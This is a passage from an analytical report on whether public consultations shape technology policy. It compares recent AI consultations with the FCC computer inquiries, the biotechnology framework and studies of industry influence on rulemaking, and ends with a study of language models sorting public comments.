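| Result | The goal stood; popular requests that suited it appear in the plan | The government dropped its preferred option and left the law on AI training alone | The group revised its draft, and SB 53 took up its main themes |
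| Date of result | July 23, 2025 | March 18, 2026 | Report: June 17, 2025; act: September 29, 2025 |

The number of responses does not predict the results. The British and American totals are close, though the American total excludes duplicates and the British one includes many template letters. Yet one government abandoned its favored policy and the other did not change course. The Californian group heard from less than 1% as many respondents as either government and made a range of revisions.

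The two countries can be compared more closely on copyright, which was the main complaint of individual respondents in the US and the whole subject in Britain. Thousands of people in each country objected to developers training models on creative work without permission. The White House published a plan that did not mention the problem, while the British government withdrew its proposal. The outcomes seem to have differed because the decision was still open in Britain, where the government had consulted the public on a choice among specific options. The US had asked for ways to promote AI.

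Part of what looks like the effect of openness may instead be an advantage for whoever defends existing law. Both governments left copyright law alone. British creators were trying to stop a change, while American creators mostly wanted the government to do something new. Stopping a change is usually easier, since a government under pressure can do nothing. British respondents also failed when they asked for something new, compulsory licensing.

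The Californian case also makes the openness argument look stronger than it is. A group of scholars can revise a report in a few weeks without losing a vote or breaking a promise. Changing government policy is harder, so the revisions in California should not count as heavily as one reversal in London.

The British case also shows how hard it is to measure openness in advance. In December 2024 the government had stated its preferred option but had not introduced a bill to carry it out, and it needed Parliament's approval to change the law. A cautious observer might still have called the decision half closed, yet the government later abandoned its preference with little difficulty. The American goal would probably have been harder to abandon, because it was the reason for the whole exercise.

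### Whether openness causes anything

Governments may consult sincerely only where they already intend to move. If so, sincere consultation and policy change occur together because both come from the same intention, and the consultation itself may add little. Newsom, for example, had said he wanted guardrails before he asked experts which ones would be suitable, and a year later he signed a law containing some. He might well have signed a similar law without any report.

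The American case also fits this objection, because the administration did not intend to change direction and did not change it. On this view, both governments had already made up their minds, and respondents looked influential in California and powerless in Washington only because California had decided to do something new.

The British case fits less well. The government announced a plan and then dropped it, much as NTIA gave up its five domains in 1998. An intention to make a change cannot explain why a government abandons it. Parliament also imposed some of the openness by requiring the government to publish an assessment of its options and report on them by a fixed date. Still, the public record cannot rule out that ministers had already lost faith in the opt-out and welcomed a reason to drop it. Pressure from the House of Lords might also have been enough on its own to make them do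 so.

The number of responses may itself have helped to open the decision. Opponents of a policy in Parliament can cite ten thousand responses against it and almost none in favor. In the US, too, rules that attract mass comments tend to attract more comments from legislators. Volume might then matter after all, though indirectly, by making a commitment harder to keep, but only where somebody with power over the decision is willing to take up the cause. Nobody with such power over OSTP seems to have done so for the 9,000 Americans who wrote in.

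Researchers can run into the same selection problem when they choose cases. Tran and colleagues chose cases in which the government had responded, which they took as a sign of a serious attempt to engage with the evidence. The Action Plan request would qualify because it led to a plan, even though its goal was never in question. A better method would be to record what officials had committed to before the comment period began and then follow each question separately, including those that produced no result.

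Submissions are more likely to influence a government that hasn't committed itself, whether or not openness is the cause, so the cause hardly matters to someone deciding whether to spend a month on one. It matters a great deal to a legislature considering whether to order a consultation. If the influence is partly due to openness, the legislature can get better results by ordering the consultation early, before officials have committed themselves. If openness is only a sign that a government was going to act anyway, ordering the consultation earlier will mostly just bring the report forward.

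## How early inquiries fixed the legal categories for computing and biotechnology

Before officials can apply a law to a new technology, they have to decide which legal category it belongs to. In the 1960s, American telephone companies were common carriers, which had to serve everyone at published rates that regulators could reject, while computer companies could charge what they liked. A firm that let customers use a distant computer over a telephone line resembled both. The category officials chose would determine which law applied, which agency enforced it, and perhaps whether the firm could afford to enter the business.

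An inquiry can settle that choice without altering a word of any rule, so studies that count changed provisions miss the effect. The argument that early inquiries fix categories for decades has four premises:

- Officials have to choose a category early, because companies need to know which rules bind them.
- The questions in the notice propose the categories, and people mostly answer in the agency's terms.
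- Later decisions cite the inquiry, because following a precedent is easier than starting again.
- Change grows costly as companies invest on the assumption that the category will last.

All of this could be true even if the agency only wrote down a distinction that everyone already accepted, and the category might have lasted just as long without the inquiry. Judging the inquiry's effect therefore requires knowing what the law was before the notice, what alternatives officials had, and whether the comments changed the distinction.

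### Computers and telephone lines

Bernard Strassburg, head of the FCC bureau in charge of telephone companies, set up a task force on data communications in 1965. *Computer Inquiry I and the Carterfone*, from History of Computer Communications, describes a dispute that made the task force's work urgent. Bunker-Ramo wanted to sell brokerage firms a computer service that would carry stock quotes, transactions and messages between branches. AT&T and Western Union refused to supply the lines. They argued that switching messages between customers was a communications service, and that offering it would bring Bunker-Ramo under regulation. In early 1966 the company introduced a modified service instead.

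The FCC opened a public inquiry that November, asking when "data processing, computer information, and message switching services" were, or should be, subject to the Communications Act of 1934, the law that covers telephone companies. The question divided the field into the kinds of service that the FCC would later rule on. Strassburg's staff were unsure whether they had covered every issue, so they treated the notice of inquiry as a draft. More than 40 organizations responded without raising a new issue, and the FCC reissued the notice in March 1967.

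Respondents may have accepted the FCC's terms because the industry already used them. They commented at length on other matters. Sixty parties sent about 3,000 pages, according to the FCC's *Interdependence of Computer and Communication Services and Facilities* (1970), and the agency hired the Stanford Research Institute to evaluate them. *The FCC and the "Pre-Internet"* (Blevins, 2016) shows that nearly every respondent that was not a telephone company complained about the telephone network. They said that the lines were slow and expensive, and that the telephone companies restricted customers' freedom to share them or attach their own equipment.

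The FCC left those complaints to other proceedings, which Blevins thinks did more for computing than the inquiry's own rulings. In 1968, less than a year after the first round of comments, the FCC struck down AT&T's ban on attaching outside equipment. The timing only suggests that the inquiry influenced this decision, since a court had referred the case to the FCC before the inquiry began. A 1976 order that let companies resell leased lines is better evidence of the inquiry's influence, because the FCC cited the inquiry as showing a large unmet demand for data communications.

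In its final decision, adopted by a vote of four to three in March 1971, the FCC left data processing unregulated and continued to regulate communications. It would classify a service that mixed the two by its main purpose. Larger telephone companies could sell data processing only through separate subsidiaries. Message switching, the service at issue in the Bunker-Ramo dispute, counted as communications. History of Computer Communications' *AT&T and Computer Inquiry I 1970-1971* notes that under these rules the Defense Department's ARPA network, the forerunner of the internet, would have had to operate as a common carrier if anyone had offered it commercially to the public.

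The 1971 decision mostly recorded existing practice. Regulators had supervised telephone service since the early 1900s but had never regulated data processing. The earliest comments all opposed regulating it, and a 1956 antitrust settlement already kept AT&T out of the business. Blevins points out that the FCC later pursued only two cases under the rules, both involving companies it already regulated. The inquiry did create new uncertainty for firms near the line between communications and data processing, which could not be sure how the FCC would classify them. Blevins thinks this uncertainty probably held back computer message services, an early form of email.

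The border soon became unworkable. Microprocessors let the terminal at the end of a telephone line process data itself, and telephone companies had begun using computers to improve their own services. The FCC opened a second inquiry in 1976 and, according to *The Legacy of the Federal Communications Commission's Computer Inquiries* (Cannon, 2003), began classifying services instead of technology. It first proposed three categories, basic voice, basic non-voice and enhanced non-voice, but later admitted that commenters had criticized every element of the proposal. In 1980 it settled on two categories. It would continue to regulate basic services, which only transmitted information, but would not regulate enhanced services, which did anything more.

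The comments influenced the FCC's decision. In its 1979 draft, the FCC planned to keep regulating enhanced services that were really communications, but it dropped that plan in the final decision. It did so partly because thousands of companies were already selling such services, and it thought any attempt to sort them would be futile. Blevins concludes that the industry's growth had largely determined the outcome. Growth explains why the FCC left the services alone, but it does not fully explain where the FCC drew the line, because the final definitions came only after commenters had attacked the earlier ones.

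An early category does not always endure. The 1971 line lasted nine years, and at least one person at the FCC worried that the new line would fail the same way. In Marcus Spectrum's *Net neutrality*, a former staff member recalls that a colleague's draft of the 1980 text began "with an air of finality we now decide". The staff member pointed out that unforeseen technological change had undone the first inquiry.

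The FCC's new distinction between basic transmission and everything built on it lasted. An appeals court upheld it in 1982, in *Computer & Communications Industry Ass'n v. Federal Communications Commission*. According to the court's opinion, the FCC saw no "enduring line of demarcation" between communications and data processing and thought only the new distinction would last. When the FCC reopened the rules a third time in the 1980s, it kept the two categories but changed how it applied them.

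By then a good deal of money depended on how a service was classified. Long-distance companies paid local telephone companies access charges for connecting calls, but enhanced-service providers were exempt. In 1987 the FCC proposed to end this exemption. The following year it found that the industry was entering a period of "rapid and substantial change" and left the exemption in place. In 1997 it again declined to impose the charges, this time on internet providers. The industry's prices had come to reflect the exemption, and ending it would have imposed a large new cost on these companies.

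### Biotechnology products under existing laws

In biotechnology, the choice was whether to regulate organisms by how they were made or by what they were for. In 1973 scientists learned to join DNA from different organisms, and some of them wrote to the president of the National Academy of Sciences about the possible dangers, according to the National Academies' *Governmental Regulation of Biotechnology*. In 1976 the National Institutes of Health issued guidelines for research that used these techniques, so the method determined whether an experiment was covered. By the early 1980s companies wanted to sell engineered products and release engineered organisms outdoors, and officials had to decide whether to regulate these activities by method too.

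A White House working group formed in spring 1984 decided that agencies should, for the most part, regulate biotechnology products under the laws that already covered their uses. On December 31, the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy published the group's proposal for a Coordinated Framework. Under the proposal, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) would treat engineered foods and drugs like any others, the EPA would review microbes used as pesticides, and the Agriculture Department would oversee engineered plants and animals.

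The Office of Science and Technology Policy's final *Coordinated Framework for Regulation of Biotechnology* appeared on June 26, 1986. The framework explained that existing laws would protect the public sooner, and give companies more certainty, than new legislation could. Biotechnology products also had so many uses that no single law seemed to fit them all. The working group wanted to ensure safety without impeding "an infant industry". When the White House (1986) announced President Reagan's approval of the framework, it said it expected the industry to become a major force in the economy.

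According to the 1986 notice, many people commented on the proposal and helped refine the requirements and the arrangements for sharing scientific advice among agencies. The notice's overview does not link particular changes to particular comments. In one of the larger changes, the EPA dropped its 1984 proposal to base reviews on the process used to engineer an organism. The Agriculture Department agreed that agencies' powers might overlap, and the framework named a lead agency where more than one would review a product. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration had proposed a policy stating that existing law already protected biotechnology workers, and it published that policy unchanged after considering the comments.

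The 1986 framework introduced the most important definitions, which were absent from the 1984 proposal. It set common definitions for two kinds of organism that would need review, pathogens and "intergeneric" organisms, the latter being those deliberately formed by combining genetic material from dissimilar sources. The Office of Science and Technology Policy called these definitions critical because they established which organisms were subject to certain kinds of review. It invited comments until August 25 but intended the policies to take effect immediately. Representatives of two scientific societies, one for ecologists and one for microbiologists, soon warned that some harmful organisms could escape full review, but agencies were already using the definitions.

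These definitions also made regulation depend again on how an organism was produced. An organism could count as intergeneric only if someone had deliberately combined the genetic material. The Agriculture Department required a permit to ship or release an engineered organism that contained genetic material from a plant pest, so an engineered plant could need a permit because of where one of its genes came from, whatever the plant was like. That test shaped the department's later rules on engineered crops. The framework combined regulation by product with regulation by method of production, although it was presented as regulation by product.

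The framework recorded existing laws, but officials chose to rely on them and could have done otherwise. The research guidelines offered a model based on technique, and the European Community adopted a law of that kind in 1990, its directive on the release of genetically modified organisms. The working group made the American choice before the public saw the notice, and the consultation then adjusted the boundaries within it.

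Later reviews did not change the basic arrangement. The White House's environmental and science offices, CEQ and OSTP, reported in a set of case studies that no approved biotechnology product had caused significant environmental harm. They said agencies would make major changes only through notice and comment. In 2016 the White House proposed an update to clarify the roles of the EPA, the FDA and the Agriculture Department, calling it a sequel to the 1986 framework.

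The policy lasted thirty years even though it was expected to evolve, but the 1984 notice may have contributed little to that. Each of the older laws already had its own agency with experienced regulators. Congress would have had to take powers from several agencies to create a single biotechnology law, which would probably have been hard whatever the notice had proposed. The framework's record also gave reformers little evidence that the arrangement had failed.

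### The 1998 report to Congress

Congress rewrote much of the Communications Act in 1996 and gave the old distinction new names. A telecommunications service carries a customer's information without changing its form or content. An information service uses telecommunications to offer ways to handle information, such as storing, processing or retrieving it. These categories closely resemble the FCC's basic and enhanced services.

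Some legislators soon worried about how the distinction would affect universal service, the program that subsidizes telephone service for rural areas and low-income people, as well as connections for schools, libraries and rural clinics. Telecommunications carriers had to pay into the program but providers of information services did not, so it might run short of money if people moved their calls to the internet. An appropriations law therefore directed the FCC (1998) to review how it had carried out the universal service provisions and to report by April 10, 1998.

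The FCC met the deadline, and its *Report to Congress* (1998) concluded that internet access was an information service. The FCC thought the subsidies were safe for the time being, since internet providers had earned about $5 billion in 1997, compared with $100 billion for long-distance companies. Internet providers also supported the program indirectly by leasing thousands of telephone lines from companies that paid into it.

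The FCC said its reading of the 1996 act reflected "continuity with pre-existing legal categories", and that Congress had endorsed the approach by writing a similar distinction into the act. The report settled how the FCC would apply the act's new terms to dial-up internet access, but the agency had exempted such services since 1980 and was unlikely to decide otherwise.

Telephone calls over the internet were harder to classify. Four senators, including Ted Stevens and Jay Rockefeller, wanted the companies that carried such calls to pay into the program. Senator John McCain, Representative Rick White and the NTIA (1998), which wrote to the FCC the day before the report came out, opposed treating them as telephone companies. The FCC described a "phone-to-phone" service by four conditions:

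- the company presents itself as offering voice or fax transmission;
- customers use ordinary telephone equipment;
- they can call ordinary telephone numbers;
- the information arrives without a net change in form or content.

The FCC said that such a service looked like telecommunications, but it declined to rule until it had a fuller record on particular services. In 2004 it ruled on one of them, holding that AT&T's phone-to-phone calls were a telecommunications service. The six-year wait weakens the premise that officials have to choose early, although they eventually used the report's tentative category.

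### From the report to Brand X

Within months, the FCC cited the report in an order about high-speed internet lines that the telephone company GTE sold (FCC, 1998). But the report left some large questions open. *Placing the Internet in a Box* (Corn-Revere and Sieradzi, 2000) devoted one section to issues that the FCC had "sidestepped or ignored" and another to decisions that were starting to treat more internet activities as telecommunications.

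The FCC's 1998 report did not settle how the law should treat an internet provider that owned the line into the customer's home. Dial-up customers bought a telephone line from a regulated carrier and internet access from another company, while cable companies sold the two together. In 2000 a federal appeals court held, in a case from Portland, Oregon, that the cable company was providing a telecommunications service along with an information service. In March 2002 the FCC ruled instead that cable internet was only an information service. It relied heavily on its 1998 report, even though that report had dealt mainly with providers that used other companies' lines.

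The same appeals court rejected the FCC's ruling, and the case went to the Supreme Court as *National Cable & Telecommunications Association v. Brand X Internet Services* (2005). Brand X was a small internet provider that stood to gain access to cable companies' lines if the law treated those companies as common carriers. The Court ruled 6–3 for the FCC. Justice Clarence Thomas wrote for the majority that the statute was ambiguous about what a cable company "offers" its customers, and that courts should accept an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous law. In dissent, Justice Antonin Scalia compared the cable company to a pizzeria that brings pizzas to people's homes but denies that it offers delivery. The majority also assumed that Congress had largely carried the FCC's old distinction between basic and enhanced services into the 1996 act.

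The Court traced the category back to the 1980 decision, and the FCC had cited the 1998 report, as one would expect if early inquiries fix categories. But the category now had a different effect. In 1980 everyone assumed that the telephone line underneath an enhanced service would remain regulated, which Blevins compares to deregulating cars while regulating the roads. After 2002, the cable company's line counted as part of the service, and common carrier rules applied to neither.

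The policy was new, though its name was old, and the FCC had to give new reasons for it. The Free State Foundation (2009), which favors light regulation, pointed to the FCC's findings from 2002 onward that broadband companies faced competition, and to the way those companies had merged transmission with data processing. Neither reason came from the 1998 report's treatment of dial-up. The report made the FCC's reading of the statute easier to defend, but it cannot have made that reading inevitable, because the appeals court read the same statute the other way two years after the report.

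### Whether categories that change were ever fixed

Broadband has switched categories several times since Brand X, which seems to refute the idea that early inquiries fix anything for decades.

| Year | Decision | Category of home broadband |
|---|---|---|
| 2002 | FCC ruling on cable internet | Information service |
| 2005 | Supreme Court upholds the ruling in Brand X; the FCC extends it to telephone companies' broadband | Information service |
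| 2015 | FCC adopts net neutrality rules | Telecommunications service |
| 2017 | FCC repeals most of those rules | Information service |
| 2024 | FCC votes to restore them; a court suspends the order | Telecommunications service, on paper |
| 2025 | A federal appeals court sets the 2024 order aside | Information service |

Brand X made these reversals possible because the Court had called the FCC's reading permissible, which left later commissioners free to adopt a different one. They did in 2015, and an appeals court upheld the change the next year under the same principle of deference. Each switch followed a change of president, so control of the FCC mattered more than anything officials had written in 1998.

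The switches were slow and difficult, though. The FCC first moved broadband into the telecommunications category in 2015, 17 years after the report to Congress. Each switch required a full rulemaking and then faced a lawsuit, and the 2017 repeal alone drew more than 20 million submissions. Even after the 2015 switch, companies kept much of the freedom they had built their businesses around, because the FCC chose not to apply many of the category's rules, including direct control of prices.

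Every reversal also stayed within the same two categories. The FCC could not create a third for broadband because Congress had written the distinction into the statute. That explains the distinction's long life better than the inquiries do. The FCC's 1971 line existed only in its own rules, and the agency replaced it within a decade. The 1980 line might also have been replaced if Congress had not adopted a very similar one in 1996. In biotechnology, too, the division of products among agencies was based on statutes, some of them decades old when the working group met.

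Legal categories become harder to change mainly when a statute sets them. Revising a statute takes a majority in both houses of Congress and usually the president's agreement. An agency can usually revise its own definitions when technology overtakes them, as the FCC did in 1980, though an industry can defend even an exemption that an agency created, as enhanced-service providers did when the FCC tried to charge them.

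The courts have since made the broadband category harder to change. In June 2024 the Supreme Court ruled that courts should no longer defer to agencies on ambiguous laws. In January 2025 the appeals court decided for itself that broadband companies offer an information service and set aside the FCC's order. Unless the Supreme Court or Congress says otherwise, a future FCC that wants to reclassify broadband will have to persuade judges that the 1996 definitions require it.

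The second computer inquiry is the strongest case of an inquiry creating a lasting legal category. Commenters rejected the FCC's three proposed categories, the FCC replaced them with two, and Congress later wrote a similar pair into law. The commenters were arguing about computer terminals and leased telephone lines, and few could have foreseen that courts would use the resulting categories to decide who regulates home internet service.

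## Whether consultation entrenches the parties consulted

Consultation entrenches parties when it gives a lasting advantage only to those an agency consulted early or often. A legal category that favors a whole industry is different, because it can also benefit companies that ignored the inquiry that led to it.

Over-representation and influence can both look like entrenchment. Suppose an agency requests comment on how AI developers should report accidents. If developers send most of the comments, they are over-represented compared with the people an accident might harm. If the agency allows more time for reports because of those comments, the developers have influence. Neither is improper in itself, since developers may well know how long an investigation takes.

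Capture is more serious, because a captured agency puts the interests of the companies it oversees ahead of the public's. The word used to suggest gifts, bribes and offers of future jobs. In *Administrative Law, Filter Failure, and Information Capture* (2010), the law professor Wendy Wagner described how companies can gain control over a regulator without any of these, by sending it more information, or more complicated information, than anyone else has the resources to check. Developers could also become entrenched without capturing the agency, if it gave them a better hearing next time because they had taken part this time.

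Each of these effects can produce a rule that one group likes, so a researcher cannot tell from the rule alone which of them occurred. Tran and colleagues cite the political scientist Daniel Carpenter's argument that a match between a rule and a group's wishes is not enough to establish capture. The group may have been right, the agency may have agreed with it from the start, or the statute may have left the agency little choice. To show capture, a researcher would also need evidence that the group moved the agency away from what the public interest required.

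Consultation could give the parties consulted a lasting advantage. A trade association that has answered one consultation keeps its staff, data and contacts, so it can answer the next one more easily. If its answers shape the rules and officials come to rely on it, newcomers have to argue against rules and habits that already suit the association. The advantage lasts if they can never catch up. There is good evidence that some organizations take part far more than others and that businesses often get what they ask for, but much weaker evidence that being consulted keeps them ahead.

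### Who takes part

In *Lost in Translation*, Aaronson and Moreno (2025) compared NTIA's 2024 request on open-weight models with AI consultations in Australia and Colombia. Australia's industry department published a discussion paper in June 2023 and took submissions for about two months. It received 510 and published 447. Individuals sent 161 (36 percent) of the published submissions, compared with about three-quarters of the comments to NTIA. Firms sent 106, research bodies 66, non-profits 65 and business associations 30.

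Colombia's science ministry gave people just over a week in early 2024 to comment on a plan for adopting AI. The draft had come out two days before the consultation opened, but the ministry did not attach it to the announcement, and one respondent had trouble finding it. Only 73 people replied, of whom 42 came from academia, 18 from the private sector and three from civil society groups. The ministry published the final plan six days after the deadline, with much the same structure and content as the draft.

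Individuals were the largest group of respondents in Australia and the US, while academics made up more than half in Colombia. The way a government consults may therefore affect who responds. Colombia's ministry had already talked to academics and industry leaders before it asked the public. They could influence the draft while it was being written, while everyone else had a few days to respond to it. This gave those consulted early a clear advantage, but one consultation is not enough to tell whether it lasted.

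Aaronson and Moreno concluded that none of the three governments had really changed policy in response to comments. This seems a little harsh on Australia, whose government published a response linking people's concerns to planned measures and set up a temporary expert group after submissions urged specialized oversight.

US climate and energy rules give better evidence about organizations that take part repeatedly. *Beyond Notice-and-Comment* (Holm and Goodwin, 2025) examines all 88,925 comments on five of these rules when they were proposed. Holm and Goodwin work for the Center for Progressive Reform, an advocacy group. Individuals sent about 98 percent of the comments, but most of these were copies of fewer than ten templates. One retired bicycle commuter wrote a paragraph about 40 years of riding to work, then pasted in a campaign's text.

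Large organizations instead wrote long technical comments on many parts of a rule, which Holm and Goodwin call "packing the record". The practice makes sense for anyone who may sue, because a party generally cannot raise an objection in court that it did not raise in detail during the comment period. Holm and Goodwin counted technical keywords, so they could tell what a comment mentioned but not how well it was argued. Their repeat players included environmental groups as well as energy companies, so regular participation does not favor only one side.

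### Whether taking part pays

Researchers have disagreed about whether businesses gain more influence from commenting than others do. According to Tran and colleagues, early studies found little evidence that businesses had disproportionate influence, but later work by Yackee and colleagues found that they did. One of the later studies, Yackee and Yackee's *A Bias Towards Business?* (2006), covered ten rules at each of four agencies. *Rulemaking in the Shade*, by Wagner, Barnes and Peters, reports that businesses sent more than 57 percent of the comments on those rules and public interest groups sent 6 percent.

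With shares like those, businesses would win most of the changes even if officials gave every comment equal weight. To find favoritism, researchers therefore have to compare how an agency treats similar requests from different people.

Two recent studies of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US stock markets, come closer to doing this. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Who Really Shapes SEC Rules?* summarizes work by Chuck Downing, Gabriel Pündrich and Gabriel Voelcker. They used a language model to classify more than 65,000 letters on 417 rules proposed between 1995 and 2024, and matched each answer to the question the SEC had asked. They then checked whether each writer agreed with the proposal and with the outcome. The table compares firms with retail investors, individuals who buy shares for themselves.

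| | Firms | Retail investors |
|---|---|---|
| Answers that agreed with the SEC's proposal | 64% | 39% |
| Agreement with the proposal, compared with the average writer on the same question | 7.9 points higher | 7.1 points lower |
| Agreement with the outcome, where the SEC adopted the provision | 1.2 points higher | Slightly lower |
| Agreement with the outcome, where the SEC dropped the provision | 8.8 points lower | About 7 points higher |
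| Answers from writers who had also met SEC officials | 15% | 1% |

Firms had most of their advantage before anyone commented, and that advantage had nearly disappeared by the time the SEC adopted a provision. Retail investors did best when the SEC abandoned one. The researchers think this is because an agency can drop a provision more easily than rewrite it. Respondents to the British copyright consultation similarly stopped the government's proposal but did not get the rule they wanted.

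The gap at the proposal stage may partly reflect who chooses to comment. A retail investor who likes a proposal has little reason to send a letter, whereas a firm's lawyers may comment either way. Contact with officials is another possible explanation. Firms that met the SEC were about 7 points more likely to agree with its proposals, and the difference was even larger for the few retail investors who got a meeting. The researchers measured agreement, not its cause, and say their results do not prove capture, since the SEC may have had good reasons to side with firms.

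In *Comments that Count*, Du, Huang and colleagues (2026) found a larger advantage for companies on a narrower set of rules. They studied more than 6,600 letters on 25 SEC rules about corporate governance, which affect how much power shareholders have over managers. About 96 percent of the letters from publicly traded companies took the managers' side, compared with 29 percent of those from academics and 8 percent of those from individuals.

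For each change in a final rule, Du and colleagues looked up the letters that the SEC cited when explaining it. Letters from companies were more likely than letters from academics to match the changes, and the SEC cited them 69 percent more often. The length and sophistication of the letters did not account for the difference. Du and colleagues suggest that the SEC pays more attention to companies partly because they can afford to sue. In 2011, for example, a business group persuaded a court to strike down a rule that would have helped shareholders nominate directors.

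This method may exaggerate the companies' influence. If a hundred people ask for the same change and the SEC cites only the best-known letters, the other writers get no credit. An agency that expects a lawsuit also has a reason to name the companies most likely to sue.

Still, share prices suggest that some of the influence was real and harmful. Companies whose letters the SEC cited when it made a change in managers' favor lost about 0.7 percent relative to the market over the three days around the final rule. Companies whose letters it did not cite for such a change gained about as much. Investors apparently thought that managers had benefited at shareholders' expense. This is stronger evidence of influence than a match between a rule and a group's wishes, though the losses fell on shareholders and not necessarily on the public.

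### Contacts before a proposal

If firms already agree with a proposal when an agency publishes it, the contacts that influenced it may have come earlier. Agencies seldom record these contacts, but the EPA did for 90 rules on toxic air pollution that it issued between 1994 and 2009. Wagner, Barnes and Peters used its files to tally who had contacted the agency and when.

The EPA logged an average of 178 contacts per rule before it published a proposal. Nearly half were letters between the agency and companies that it had formally asked for information. The rest were informal meetings, calls and letters. Industry averaged 84 of these informal contacts per rule, state regulators nine and public interest groups 0.7.

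Industry dominated the comment period too, though less completely, sending 81 percent of the comments. Public interest groups commented on fewer than half of the rules. About 83 percent of the significant changes the EPA then made weakened the rule. The agency rejected roughly a third of requests to weaken a rule and more than half of requests to strengthen one.

These figures have weaknesses. The law did not require the EPA to log early contacts, so the files are incomplete, although former staff told the researchers that the agency had not favored any group when deciding what to log. The students who classified the changes often disagreed with each other and could not reliably tell large changes from small ones. The EPA may also have proposed stricter limits than it wanted, expecting to give some of them up.

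The number of contacts is also a poor guide to what happened in them. Wagner and colleagues quote a corporate official who spent about nine months leading work on a 300-page draft regulation, with technical data, and gave it to the EPA before the agency had really begun its own. The official thought it had "a tremendous impact". A draft like that would count as one contact, and so would a phone call to ask about a deadline.

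### Why agencies rely on industry

The EPA had reason to talk to industry so often, because the Clean Air Act required it to base its limits on the cleanest plants already operating in each industry, and the companies that owned those plants had the measurements. The EPA would have needed these measurements even if it had never dealt with the companies before. Much of industry's advantage therefore came from having the data, and consultation gave companies a chance to use that advantage. This weakens the case for entrenchment, which requires consultation itself to create an advantage.

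Public interest groups may have unintentionally increased the EPA's reliance on industry. Courts set deadlines for 73 percent of the rules after lawsuits that Wagner and colleagues believe came mostly or entirely from such groups. The suits forced the EPA to act, but a rushed agency depends more on whoever can answer its technical questions quickly, and the groups that had sued seldom went on to argue about the details.

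Agencies working on AI also depend on companies for facts, because developers know things about their own models that outsiders do not. Tran and colleagues studied 2,664 substantial comments from 40 federal proceedings on AI and found that, at equal length, comments from universities and civil society groups cited more than twice as many sources as comments from businesses. Universities cited research articles about eight times as often as businesses, which relied mostly on websites. If companies were using comments for information capture, one might expect their comments to contain the most evidence.

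Trade associations cited more sources than their members did, especially laws and government documents. Companies may leave the legal argument to their associations. If so, a company's own comment understates the evidence for its position.

Tran and colleagues also counted how often commenters cited work by their own organizations. More than half did so at least once, but 38 commenters made 55 percent of these self-citations. The 38 included 13 civil society groups, ten businesses, nine universities and six trade associations. If some organizations are trying to fill the record with their own evidence, they are not all from industry.

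These results count against the simple claim that companies overwhelm officials with research, but they do not rule out information capture. The researchers compared comments of equal length, but information capture works partly through volume, and businesses sent more comments than any other group. The researchers also left out reports attached to comments. And a company's most useful information may be something only it knows, such as the results of an internal test, so it has nothing to cite.

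The study's main limitation is that it measures what commenters supplied, not what officials did with it. An agency might ignore a university's forty references and act on one sentence from a developer. Tran and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and note that many of the proceedings have not led to a regulation that could be compared with the comments.

Spangher and colleagues are more confident about information capture. They found that 63 percent of industry's claims in federal rulemaking were about economic costs and benefits, and 67 percent of law firms' claims were about legal authority. Agencies have to deal with both subjects, while individuals spread their claims over many others. Spangher and colleagues say this confirms Wagner's theory. The finding shows that industry and law firms write about subjects agencies have to address. They would do that whether or not it worked, so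 the finding does not show that they control anyone.

Companies can also influence AI policy in ways that don't appear in a docket. Tran and colleagues mention lobbying, the media, testimony to Congress and funding for academic research. Wei and colleagues interviewed AI policy experts for *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), and the experts most often pointed to agenda-setting, meaning influence over which problems the government takes up. Interviews like these record what well-placed people believe, but cannot measure how much each channel matters. If the experts are right, though, a company may have its most important influence before the agency writes its questions, so its comment may not need many references.

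### Whether newcomers can catch up

Some evidence suggests that newcomers can overcome the advantage of earlier participants, in which case entrenchment would not last. Retail investors can help stop SEC proposals, and the few who meet officials seem to benefit at least as much as firms do.

Public attention may help as well. Newspapers covered 12 of the EPA's 90 air pollution rules, and public interest groups sent an average of almost ten comments on each of those, compared with between one and two on each of the others. But most of the articles appeared after the comment period closed, so the groups' activity may have attracted the reporters.

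Newcomers also have to stay involved after the agency publishes its final rule. The EPA revised about 70 percent of the air pollution rules at least once, mostly without asking for comments again. Wagner and colleagues also describe a case from Cary Coglianese's work in which 267 individuals and groups commented on a rule about wood preservatives, but only three groups went on to court. Two environmental organizations that had won changes during the rulemaking did not take part in the lawsuit, and some of those changes were lost in court.

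Industry dominated the air pollution rules under both Clinton and George W. Bush. Early results showed few significant differences between the two administrations in who took part or who got their way. This is probably the best evidence of a lasting advantage, but industry also had more money and technical knowledge under both presidents, which could have kept it ahead even without earlier consultations.

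To separate the two explanations, a researcher would need to follow similar organizations, only some of which an agency happened to consult early, through later proceedings. If the ones it had consulted did better, consultation would be the likely reason. None of these studies makes that comparison. They show that the same kinds of organization keep taking part and often do well, which either entrenchment or unequal resources could explain.

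Entrenchment also depends on the agency keeping its role. The organizations that NTIA cited so often in 2024 may have gained some standing with its staff. Six months later, a new president had revoked the order that required the report, and the White House science office was requesting comments instead. Responsibility for AI policy has shifted too often for most such advantages to become entrenched.

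### Language models as readers and writers

At least seven federal agencies report using AI tools to help analyze comments, according to Spangher and colleagues. Unlike the software that finds duplicate letters, a language model can sort comments by subject. If it puts an unusual argument under a familiar heading, officials may never notice what was unusual about it. People who write in the terms officials already use would then have one more advantage.

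*When Models Disagree* (Najera, Moon and colleagues, 2026) tested how consistently models do this work by giving four of them the same 1,260 comments on an Agriculture Department proposal about which foods stores must stock to accept food stamps. In a sample, each model matched human readers on 93 to 96 percent of comments when judging whether they supported or opposed the proposal. The models agreed with one another much less about what the commenters were saying.

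| How the four models labeled a comment | With themes of their own | With 17 categories written by experts |
|---|---|---|
| All gave it the same theme | 1.4% | 29.9% |
| They split between two themes | 13.9% | 49.0% |
| They gave it three or four themes | 78.3% | 12.4% |
| They disagreed on whether it supported the proposal | 6.3% | 8.7% |

These figures treat different wordings of the same theme as a match. In one comment, a convenience store worker wrote that fixed stocking requirements would leave perishable food to spoil. One model labeled the comment a complaint about waste, while the others labeled it a complaint about burdens on small stores. Both labels are reasonable, but an official looking for evidence about food waste would find the comment only under the first.

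The models agreed with each other more often when they used the experts' categories, but they still chose the same category as a human reader between 41 and 70 percent of the time, depending on the model. Najera and colleagues argue that a fixed list of categories can hide the different ways of reading a comment. They recommend running several models and having staff read the comments on which the models disagree, so that staff spend their limited time on the hard cases.

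The study covers one docket, and newer models may agree with each other more. It also did not measure how often human readers disagree. The contractors who sort comments for the EPA sometimes misread them too, so switching to a model might not make an agency less consistent. But a single model would apply its own reading to the whole docket, whereas people on a team would make different mistakes from one another.

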